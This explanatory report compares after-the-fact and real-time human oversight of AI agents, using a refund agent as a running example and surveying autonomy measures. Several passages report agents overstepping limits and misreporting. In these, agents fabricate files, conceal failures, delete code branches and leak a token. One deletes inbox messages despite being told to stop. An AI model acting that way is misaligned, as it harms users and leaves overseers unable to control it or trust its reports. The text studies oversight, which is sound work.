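# Supervising autonomous AI decisions after the fact: when it is justified and how it compares with real-time human oversight

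## What does it mean to supervise an AI decision after the fact?

After-the-fact supervision is a way of keeping people in charge of an AI system that acts without asking them first. People examine the system's decisions once they have taken effect, and can undo them, compensate for them or restrict the system. Regulators also call it "a posteriori" or "ex post" supervision. The usual alternative is real-time oversight, where a person approves each action in advance, or watches the system at work and can stop it.

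Interest in supervising AI decisions after the fact is mostly due to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by operating other software. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) observe in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that people who buy an agent are partly paying not to have to approve every step. A system's decision autonomy is the degree to which it makes and carries out decisions without a person's involvement. An autonomy measure expresses that degree as a level, a score or a set of scores for a system in actual use.

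### One wrong refund, three arrangements

A retailer might use an AI customer-service agent to decide 10,000 refund requests a month. Amazon Web Services added agents of this kind to its customer-service software in November 2026, PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). According to Digital Today, IBM vice president Suja Viswesan described a failure in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

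The retailer's agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and sends the money if the request qualifies. An accountable person sets action limits in advance, and the agent may act within them without approval. Suppose the limits are $200 per refund and 30 days from delivery.

A customer now asks for a $180 refund on headphones that arrived 44 days ago. A replacement cable on the same order arrived 12 days ago. The agent mistakes the cable's delivery date for the headphones' and grants the refund. If one request in 200 has this pattern and the amounts are similar, the agent makes the same mistake 50 times a month and wrongly refunds about $9,000.

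Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree before the agent carries out an action. A clerk sees the proposed refund before the money leaves the retailer's account, and can reject it, change the amount or write to the customer first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes one such product, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which offers either a simple confirmation or a "return of control" that lets the person change the details before the agent acts.

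Whether the clerk catches the mistake depends a good deal on what the screen shows. If it shows only "Headphones, $180, within return period", the clerk has only the agent's conclusion to check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. Shi and DiFranzo want the check to draw on the underlying records of price, policy and identity, because the agent's summary can repeat the agent's error.

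Reviewing 10,000 requests at two minutes each also takes about 333 hours, roughly the monthly working time of two full-time employees. Those employees will see 199 sound proposals for every bad one, and people tend to check less when a system is usually right, which is known as automation complacency. A clerk who approves everything without reading it leaves the decisions to the agent. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The agent's actual autonomy, meaning its autonomy in use, is then higher than its stated autonomy.

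Live supervision, or "human on the loop", removes the queue. The agent pays without waiting for approval, while a supervisor watches and can stop or correct it. If the requests come in during office hours, the supervisor sees about one a minute, each for a few seconds and with less detail than the clerk had. The supervisor can stop a payment only in the gap between the agent's decision and the payment itself. A ten-minute gap leaves time to save the $180, but if the agent pays immediately, the supervisor can only stop the next refund. According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), this kind of supervision requires a person who understands the system and its outputs and can intervene before the harm occurs.

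Real-time oversight consists of prior approval and live supervision. The EDPS considers it the most consequential form because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect.

Under after-the-fact supervision, the customer has the money that afternoon, and a reviewer opens the case some weeks later, perhaps because it fell into a random sample. If the reviewer examines 500 of the month's 10,000 decisions, the review rate is 5 per cent. The reviewer has more to work with than either of the others: the full record of the agent's steps, the courier's delivery data, whatever the customer did next, and other refunds for comparison. This evidence makes the cable's date much easier to spot.

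By the time the reviewer sees the decision, the money has gone. Reversibility means how fully and how quickly someone can undo the effects of an action, and a refund is partly reversible. The retailer can ask for the $180 back, or write it off and keep the customer. Shi and DiFranzo group issued refunds with cancelled reservations, as actions that may need compensation because nobody can simply roll them back. The reviewer can more easily prevent future errors, by having the date lookup corrected or the agent suspended. How much that helps depends on the detection delay, which is the time or the number of decisions between a fault's first appearance and its discovery. After three weeks, the agent has decided about 7,000 more requests, about 35 of them wrongly. An executive at the contract-software company Agiloft, whom Digital Today also quotes, warns that autonomous systems sometimes fail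 quietly and at scale.

The "loop" phrases do not reliably distinguish these arrangements. In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), uses "human-on-the-loop" for people who intervene after the fact. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same phrase for a person who supervises the system but does not usually need to intervene. Two retailers could therefore both report a human on the loop when one has a supervisor monitoring decisions live and the other has an auditor who reviews them weekly.

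### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" for the whole field and divide it into control and oversight. Control acts on the system's operation, before or while it runs, to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and is used to find failures, repair them, or give an organisation reasons to prevent future ones. They take the distinction from research on company boards, where control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching over what others do without doing it oneself.

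The retailer's $200 limit and the clerk's power to reject are both controls. Software developers who work with coding agents rely on similar limits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that part of their oversight work is configuring and constraining the agent before they hand it a task. The reviewer who reads last month's refunds and the manager who rewrites the refund policy in response both exercise oversight.

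Timing only partly separates oversight from control. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person follows the system in real time, and they count red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail, often before its release) as oversight. Live supervision can therefore involve both, because a person who is overseeing a system by watching it exercises control when they stop it.

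Whether a review counts as after the fact also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as an outsider who oversees the line, or as the human in the loop of a larger system. Similarly, suppose the agent approves refunds all day, a clerk reviews the list at six in the evening, and the bank sends the payments at midnight. The clerk is reviewing decisions the agent has already made, but this is prior approval because none of them has taken effect. The retailer should treat a review as after the fact only if it happens once the money has moved.

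Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent failures only through control. Discovering the mix-up of dates does not recover the $9,000, and it prevents further errors only if someone then fixes the lookup or tightens a limit. They see some value in reviews that come too late to stop a failure, because managers take more care if they expect scrutiny, the organisation can avoid repeating the failure, and other firms can learn from it.

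### What monitoring contributes

Monitoring is the continuous recording and automated checking of what a system does. Live supervisors need it to flag unusual conversations, because nobody can read every conversation as it happens, and later reviewers need the records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats continuous monitoring as a separate mode, alongside real-time and retrospective oversight, and suggests that agents may need all three.

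Monitoring alone is neither kind of supervision. In Manheim and Homewood's example of anomaly detection, software flags something unusual, and a person who receives the alert uses a control to intervene. If nobody reads the alert, the flag is stored in a database and the retailer's refunds continue. If the software blocks the payment itself, it has become a control, in effect one more action limit.

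Monitoring can also miss an error when it relies on the same wrong information as the agent. A check that compares the refund date with the date the agent used would pass all 50 wrong refunds, while a check against the courier's data could flag them on the first day. Shi and DiFranzo argue more generally that a checker with the same model, context and evidence as the agent can miss the same errors.

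They also examined whether public accounts of agent systems describe more than recording. Of 63 documents, 46 of them research papers, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces of the agent's actions. Only 6 clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, 2 clearly described a way to recover from a wrong one, and 1 clearly described how an affected person could contest it. The counts are weak evidence of how common such safeguards are, because a single coder graded a hand-picked sample and companies may have safeguards that they do not publish. But they suggest that designers find it much easier to describe a log than to describe what should happen when the log reveals a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log can be evidence when someone has to answer for an action, but that making them answer requires a separate procedure.

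### The minimum

For the retailer to count as supervising its agent after the fact, it needs at least these five things:

- A trustworthy record. It should connect the customer's request, the version of the policy in force, the data that the agent used and the payment that followed. Shi and DiFranzo ask for records that reveal tampering but contain no more personal data than the purpose requires. The agent's own summary of its reasons is no substitute.
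- A reviewer who can recognise a mistake. Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as the condition on which all oversight rests. A second review can make up for a reviewer's slips, they argue, but not for a lack of the understanding needed to find a given type of failure. Someone who does not know that one order can have two delivery dates will pass the headphones every time.
- A standard to judge by. "Within 30 days of delivery" has to state which delivery. Otherwise the reviewer can only disagree with the agent, and nobody can say how many of the 10,000 decisions were wrong.
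- A remedy. The retailer must know what it can reverse, what it can only compensate, who does it and by when. This includes customers whom the agent wrongly refused. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving people an identifier for the decision, so that they can challenge it without access to the retailer's internal records.
- Power to restrict the system. The reviewer, or someone who has to act on the reviewer's findings, must be able to lower the agent's limits or take it out of service. AESIA expects a means of immediate deactivation whichever arrangement an organisation chooses.

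Many organisations will have some of these and lack others. If a retailer keeps excellent records but has no one authorised to suspend the agent, its losses can continue even after it has documented them in detail.

### Does the need for a person beforehand fall or rise?

As systems become more autonomous, one can argue that people should approve less in advance, or that they should approve more.

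One argument for less real-time review is that human attention is limited. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, would let routine work proceed within declared limits, and warns that reviews get worse when approval requests are too frequent or too rushed. A clerk with 20 difficult cases a day will probably judge them better than a clerk with 500 easy ones. People are also slow and expensive compared with software, so the essay *Human in the counterfactual loop* considers involving a person in each decision with only a small probability. On this view, a system that can handle more by itself needs fewer people approving its decisions in advance, and their time is better spent on exceptions and later review.

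Review after the fact may not be enough, because an autonomous system can do harm before anyone looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents' mistakes can be costly or irreversible, that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch them, and that no test before release can cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent could take. It concludes that people have to assess agents while they run. Gipiškis and colleagues also argue that risks grow with autonomy and that damage can go undetected for long periods. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, later review alone is insufficient for irreversible actions, including financial transactions, but only where the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. A wrong refund of $180 would hardly meet that threshold, but a decision to close a customer's account and keep the balance might.

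The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman disputes an assumption that both arguments tend to make, that more autonomy means less human control. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which draws on his work, describes the two as independent dimensions that can both be high. For example, the retailer's agent could decide 9,900 requests alone and hold the 100 least reversible ones for a clerk. Shi and DiFranzo add that when people stop approving each step, someone still has to set the limits beforehand and validate and repair the results afterwards.

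Suppose the retailer raises the agent's limit from $200 to $2,000 and lets it negotiate partial refunds. By the argument from attention, the retailer should drop routine approvals and have the clerks review refunds afterward. By the argument from damage, the change makes it more important for a clerk to check refunds before the money leaves. The choice depends on facts about the particular system, such as how many wrong refunds the clerks actually stop, how long reviewers take to find the others, and how much of the money the retailer recovers.

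## How can the autonomy of a deployed system be measured?

Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 1,500 are for more than $200 and 100 are for more than $2,000. If it raises the agent's limit from $200 to $2,000, the clerks will decide 100 requests a month instead of 1,500. The agent is clearly more autonomous, but how much more is less clear, as is how its autonomy compares with that of another retailer's agent. A rule that ties supervision to autonomy would require answers to both questions. Researchers have tried to measure autonomy by assigning levels, inspecting code, averaging several scores into an index, and counting what happens when people use the system.

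### Levels

Engineers have graded automation in levels since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own scale, SAE J3016. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which traces this history, takes its levels for AI agents from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and they name each level after the role that remains for the user:

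- Level 1, operator. The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A clerk handles the refund and has the agent look up the order.
- Level 2, collaborator. Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- Level 3, consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences. The user can comment or request changes, but may have no way to take over.
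- Level 4, approver. The agent turns to the user only when it cannot continue, or when an action falls into a specified risk category. The retailer's agent works this way, since it passes requests above its limit to a clerk.
- Level 5, observer. The agent does everything, and the user can only follow the logs.

The "user" in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request. A coding assistant's user is usually also its supervisor, but the refund agent's user is the customer. If the agent asks the customer five questions before paying, its user is quite involved, even though nobody at the retailer takes part. The scale therefore gives a sensible result here only if the retailer uses it to measure the clerk's involvement instead of the customer's.

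*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents. It rated chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, the person designing an agent works with it at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email. HubSpot's Breeze agents operate at levels 1 to 3 during design and at level 5 when they run on automatic triggers. ChatGPT Agent spans levels 2 to 4 within one interface. A level therefore describes a particular deployment, so a vendor cannot specify it in advance for the product.

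The Index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, only four of 30 of whom offered substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour, and they graded configurable platforms by the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. Their levels therefore indicate what the products allow. The Index also includes only agents at level 2 or above, so the spread of levels is weak evidence about AI products in general.

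Autonomy can be rated on several scales, so "level 3" is ambiguous unless the scale is named. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares them. The term "consultant" refers to the AI system at level 2 of a scale by Morris and colleagues, but to the human at level 3 of Feng's. The top step of the OECD's four-step scale is for systems that act entirely on their own, whether someone reviews their decisions afterwards or nobody ever does. An older scale by Simmler and Frischknecht, reproduced in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), separates the two cases. An "off the loop" system acts and then informs a person, while an "out of the loop" system acts without informing anyone.

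Levels are also coarse. The refund agent is at level 4 whether its limit is $200 or $2,000. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a work on AI agents for chemistry, suggests also reporting the number of mandatory human approvals divided by the number of consequential decisions. For the refund agent, this ratio falls from 15 per cent to 1 per cent when the limit rises from $200 to $2,000.

### What the code permits

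Cihon and colleagues read the software around the model to see how much autonomy its developers gave it. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and looked for settings that stop the agent from running code, confine its code to a container (a sealed-off part of the computer), or determine whether it asks for human input always, only at the end, or never. Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications on five attributes and then agreed on a score.

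| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at low / middle / high | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Restricted internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host computer | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed sequence | Interaction has no set end | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
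| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all the attributes it was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. Agreement was lowest on actions, arguably the attribute most relevant to potential damage. The researchers explain that developers can add their own tools or another framework, so the AutoGen settings do not show everything an application can do. The low figure may also be partly a statistical effect, since kappa tends to drop when nearly all cases fall into one category, as eight of the ten did here.

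The method is appealing because nobody has to run the agent. An inspector can examine it cheaply before it has paid anyone, and can establish facts that matter to the retailer, such as whether the payment software enforces the $200 limit or the limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, which the agent may fail to follow. However, inspection requires access to the code, and ten open-source applications built on one framework are a small sample to generalise from.

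Code is a poorer guide to what people do. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for human input can continue without it after a delay if its developer also set an automatic reply. In two of the applications, a person interacted with one sub-agent while the sub-agents that did the work ran without human involvement. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suspect the answer depends on which actions require approval.

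### Averaging the parts

A single number would make comparison easier. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, proposes an Autonomy Index between 0 and 1, calculated as (D + E + R + M) / 4. Each part also runs from 0 to 1:

- D, decision independence, is the proportion of operational decisions that the system executes without a human override.
- E, execution autonomy, is the extent to which the system carries out its own conclusions.
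- R, real-time adaptive responsiveness, reflects whether feedback from the environment changes what the system does as it runs.
- M, model self-modification capacity, reflects whether the system can change its own parameters or decision policy without outside reprogramming.

A refund program that follows fixed rules and pays every qualifying customer without human involvement has D and E equal to 1. It neither adapts nor changes its rules, so R and M are 0, and the index is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. A second system adapts to new fraud patterns by the minute and retrains itself every night, but it only advises a clerk, who makes each decision and sends the money. Its D and E are 0 and its R and M are 1, so its index is also 0.5. The two systems have the same index even though the first might send 10,000 payments a month that no person has seen and the second sends none.

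The average also allows trade-offs that make no sense for supervision. If the retailer took its clerks off another 4,000 of the 10,000 decisions, D would rise by 0.4 and the index by 0.1. The retailer could offset this by reducing M by 0.4, for example by restricting the agent's retraining, and report no change in autonomy.

Even the value of D depends on how it is interpreted. A clerk who approves everything never overrides the agent, so on a literal reading D is 1. If D is meant to measure decisions made without a person, it is 0 for the same clerk. Two assessors who agree on all the facts could therefore differ by 0.25 on the index.

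Nogay gives values that he labels illustrative, not measured: 0.65 for smart electricity grids, 0.60 for research laboratories, and 0.80 for both finance and manufacturing. Nogay describes finance and manufacturing quite differently despite their shared score, and distinguishes them with another number for how deeply AI is embedded in physical and data infrastructure. The index was meant to help judge whether AI is becoming a general-purpose technology like electricity, and a rough average may be good enough for that.

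Researchers in robotics have had similar difficulties for longer. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) reviews three decades of scales and formulas, including earlier averages. It describes a trial of ten frameworks on six unmanned aircraft. Four frameworks could classify all six aircraft, but only one could do so unambiguously, and it still did not distinguish an aircraft with unsupervised capabilities from one that a person flew entirely by remote control.

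### Counting what happens in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a large study of deployed agents. It draws on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and from its public API, which other companies use to run their own agents.

Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by timing each "turn", from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models cannot fully explain it. Duration is a weak proxy for autonomy because a faster model does the same unsupervised work in less time.

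In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to around 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the study also mentions other explanations. The product asks for approval by default, so some people may just have taken time to change the setting, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption also shows only that someone was paying attention during that turn, so the figures don't establish how closely experienced users were watching in the other roughly 91 per cent.

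Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls made through its API, such as running a piece of code or sending a message, from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. The share involving a person was 67 per cent for complex tasks and 87 per cent for the simplest ones. Claude judged 0.8 per cent of the actions irreversible. Sorting customer-service requests was among the uses that scored above 6 for autonomy.

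These percentages have several weaknesses, most of which Anthropic points out:

- The data come from one company's models, and almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering.
- Claude did the scoring. In manual checks it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the figures for involvement are upper bounds.
- Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests, or know whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.
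- Each call counts separately, so agents that make many calls dominate the sample. If the refund agent makes nine lookups for every payment, only 10 per cent of its calls move money, even if every single request ends in a payment.

In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) added a measure of who decides what. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. The split between planning and execution would suit the retailer, where people write the refund policy and the agent applies it. But the analysis covers only interactive sessions and leaves out the substantial amount of work that agents do unattended, where later review matters most.

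Another approach is to count human interventions per completed task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, add up the interventions on all the tasks an agent completes successfully. They also report the share of tasks it completes with at most k interventions, written TCR@k. Suppose the refund agent, under the $200 limit, completes 8,500 of 10,000 requests alone, 1,200 with one intervention by a clerk and 300 with two. TCR@0 is then 85 per cent, TCR@1 is 97 per cent and TCR@2 is 100 per cent. The clerks intervene 1,800 times, or 0.18 times per completed request.

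Kolluri and colleagues built the measure to compare defences against malicious instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads. No people took part. Software counted the actions that it could not show to comply with a security policy, assuming that a person would approve each one. On a benchmark called AgentDojo, an agent that planned around the policy reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier design. One of its techniques was to ask for a single endorsement of an email containing ten tasks instead of ten separate approvals. This makes sense as engineering, but it makes the count depend on how the designer groups the requests for approval, so a clerk who approves 50 refunds with one click counts as intervening once.

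The benchmark also comes with correct answers, which the retailer does not have. The agent gets 50 refunds a month wrong because of the mixed-up delivery dates, and until a reviewer finds these errors, they look like tasks that the agent completed without help.

A system's measured autonomy can differ greatly depending on whether steps or whole cases are counted. *The Stochastic Gap* applies a model of autonomy to a log of purchasing work and finds that the share of steps a system could safely take alone is much higher than the share of whole cases it could safely handle alone.

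*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) attributes the difference to ambiguity that compounds across steps. If each of ten independent steps has a 98 per cent chance of needing no human intervention, only about 82 per cent of cases will need none. A vendor could truthfully advertise the per-step figure to a buyer as the system's autonomy and report the per-case figure to a regulator.

Interventions may fall because the agent needs less help or because it has stopped asking for it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes two measures that distinguish these explanations. Escalation recall is the share of cases requiring a person in which the agent asked before acting. Escalation precision is the share of the agent's requests in which the person changed the outcome or confirmed that approval was necessary. If 120 refunds needed a clerk's approval and the agent referred 100, of which 90 were among the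 120, its precision is 90 per cent. Its recall is 75 per cent, because it issued the other 30 without approval.

### Autonomy is neither capability nor risk

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's ability is a poor measure of its autonomy, although there are many more tests of ability. In their view, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unattended.

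*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) scores autonomy task by task, according to how far an agent delegates to, consults and collaborates with its user. The agents were tested in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy had only a weak link to costs. Companies near the start of the chain did better with more autonomy, while those near the customer did worse. A game is limited evidence about real companies, but the results suggest that a high autonomy score does not indicate a good agent.

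Autonomy and risk need separate measures. In Anthropic's data, routine checks on whether a system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that reads files without supervision to an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Judged by their actions alone, the file-reading agent is safer, although access to sensitive data could change that.

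Cihon and colleagues partly mix autonomy with potential harm, because two of their five attributes, actions and environment, concern the damage an agent could do. This is a minor problem as long as the attributes are kept separate. In a combined score, a dangerous agent under close supervision could look the same as a harmless one that runs unsupervised.

### When approval is a formality

*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) notes that a system may behave with less or more autonomy than its designers stated, and proposes estimating the level by comparing the system's observed actions with a table of human actions. The paper outlines this method in theory but does not test it. The method also relies on resemblance to human behaviour, which is different from acting without human involvement.

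A September 2026 working draft by Hsu and colleagues sorts financial agents into five tiers, T0 to T4, by how people supervise them. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or encounters a defined hazard. At T4, it acts within limits without real-time approval, and a person is told afterwards. An agent qualifies for T2 only if its approval log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent belongs in T3, even if it is configured to require approval.

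The evidence they suggest collecting includes:

- the distribution of times that reviewers take to approve
- the rates at which they edit and reject proposals
- whether the screen names the specific account or record that the action will affect
- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The tester inserts proposals that are materially wrong and intercepts them before they can do harm.

Planted errors are the most informative of these. A rejection rate near zero may mean that the clerks aren't checking carefully or that the agent is nearly always right, and a clerk can look at a screen for two minutes while thinking about something else. Suppose the retailer plants 40 wrong refunds among the month's proposals and its clerks stop six of them, or 15 per cent. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 29 per cent, but even at 29 per cent most of the 50 real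 errors would be getting through.

A system's actual autonomy can differ widely from its stated autonomy. If errors are spread evenly across decisions, the share of errors that people stop is roughly the share of decisions they review multiplied by the share of errors they catch in those decisions. At this retailer, clerks must approve every refund but catch only 15 per cent of the wrong ones, so 85 per cent go out. A competitor's clerks review only 15 per cent of requests and catch 80 per cent of the errors in them, so they stop 12 per cent of all wrong refunds and 88 per cent go out. People therefore stop about the same share of errors at both companies, even though the first company's agent officially decides nothing alone and the second's decides 85 per cent of requests alone.

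### Gaming

California's motor vehicle department uses a disengagement rate for self-driving cars, based on how often the automated driving gives way to a human during tests. Gyagenda and Roth point out that a company can lower its rate by choosing the route, time of day, trip length or weather. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim for it. They also note that manufacturers assign their own cars an SAE automation level.

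The retailer could do the same by sending awkward requests to a separate human queue, so that the agent handles only easy ones and seldom needs a clerk. Carmakers want few interventions because that makes their cars look good, but the retailer would want to show many if higher autonomy brought stricter duties. The easiest way to produce them would be to have a clerk press an approval button all day, so a rule based on the number of approvals would encourage approvals that involve little scrutiny.

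Catch rates are harder to inflate with clicks, but the retailer could still inflate them by planting errors that anyone would notice or by warning its clerks which week the test will take place. Someone other than the retailer should therefore choose the cases and the timing. Hsu and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for tests by a qualified independent assessor, and Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates of autonomy.

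### Measures that could carry a rule

A supervisory rule needs a measure that different assessors can reproduce and that changes when people's role in the decisions changes. The averaged index meets neither requirement. Turn length is no better, because it depends on the model's speed and doesn't show whether anyone is watching. Anthropic's risk and autonomy scores are useful for spotting trends across many customers, but the company treats them as comparative indicators, and they would be an unreliable basis for imposing a duty on one retailer.

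A rule could use autonomy levels for an initial sorting if it specifies the scale and whose involvement counts, and applies the scale to each deployment. Code inspection can then confirm facts that do not depend on people, such as whether the payment software enforces the limit. Raters agreed fairly well on orchestration and human involvement, but a rule could rely on their ratings of the agent's actions only with a fuller inventory of its tools.

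The best candidate for a single measure of autonomy is the share of whole cases in which a person must approve a consequential decision, adjusted for the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. An outsider can check both parts, and adding approvals without real review does not improve the result. Escalation recall would also be useful for agents that decide when to ask. The amounts at stake and the reversibility of the actions should be recorded separately, much as Hsu and colleagues record them alongside the tier, because a $2,000 limit exposes the retailer to larger losses than a $200 limit even if the clerks see the same share of cases.

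Any of these figures can go out of date quickly. In Hsu and colleagues' approach, assessments expire after a set period, or sooner if the system changes materially, for example through a new model, an additional tool or wider access. The retailer would have to measure again after raising the limit, or after a software update that changed how often the agent asks for help, even if the limit stayed the same.

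## How well does real-time human oversight work?

People can prevent irreversible harm only by stepping in before or during the act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, makes this the core of its case for real-time oversight. It lists actions agents can take while nobody is looking, such as deleting files, exposing private data and making unauthorised payments. If the refund agent publishes a customer's bank details, a reviewer who finds out three weeks later can take the page down but cannot retrieve copies other people have already made.

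The paper also argues that an agent's finished work can hide errors made along the way. Agents sometimes call tools that do not exist, give real tools the wrong parameters or misreport what a tool returned, and later steps then build on the mistake. Agents can also conceal failures in their reports. In research the paper cites, they replaced sources they could not reach and fabricated files. Suppose the refund agent cannot reach the courier's system, makes up a delivery date inside the 30 days and pays the $180 refund. That refund would look exactly like a correct one afterward, but a supervisor who saw the lookup fail could have stopped the payment.

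The argument from hidden errors supports real-time oversight less strongly than the argument from irreversible harm. Hidden errors mean that reading the agent's output is not enough, but a reviewer with the full log could still find the failed lookup a week later. The case for real-time oversight therefore rests mainly on actions that nobody can undo, and on the difficulty of ruling them out before release. The paper notes that testing an agent over many steps costs so much more than testing single answers that most companies deploying agents cannot afford reliable coverage.

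Agents sometimes take such actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log in which its coding agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and did not stop when she told it to. She was overseeing the agent in real time, but her only control was an instruction that no software enforced.

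### What the overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for meeting that standard. The overseer must have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own attention and actions, and intend to do the job properly. The retailer's clerks therefore need enough time, information, competence and authority.

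Time is often the first thing human reviewers run short of. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that people follow a system's suggestion closely when they have very little time to decide. Two minutes per refund may be enough for a reviewer on an ordinary day, but probably not in January, when the Christmas returns arrive.

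A request for approval can mislead a reviewer even when everything on the screen is true. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps earlier, the agent copied raw invoice rows into a file, and it now asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient and file name don't show where the contents came from. Showing people everything causes other problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they read long records of an agent's actions, while shorter summaries could hide the errors.

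Competent people also defer to machines. Barot describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, either alone or with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. The two groups performed about equally well overall, and both did worse than the system. But when the recommendation was wrong, the clinicians who saw it did worse than those who worked alone.

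Finally, the overseer needs the authority to reject a decision and a control that works. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that make no difference, such as a broken stop button. Even a working button may go unused if pressing it makes the overseer's job harder. A clerk who has to write a report for every rejection or clear 30 requests an hour has a reason to approve. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, and they can leave the clerk with the blame.

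### Why people stop checking

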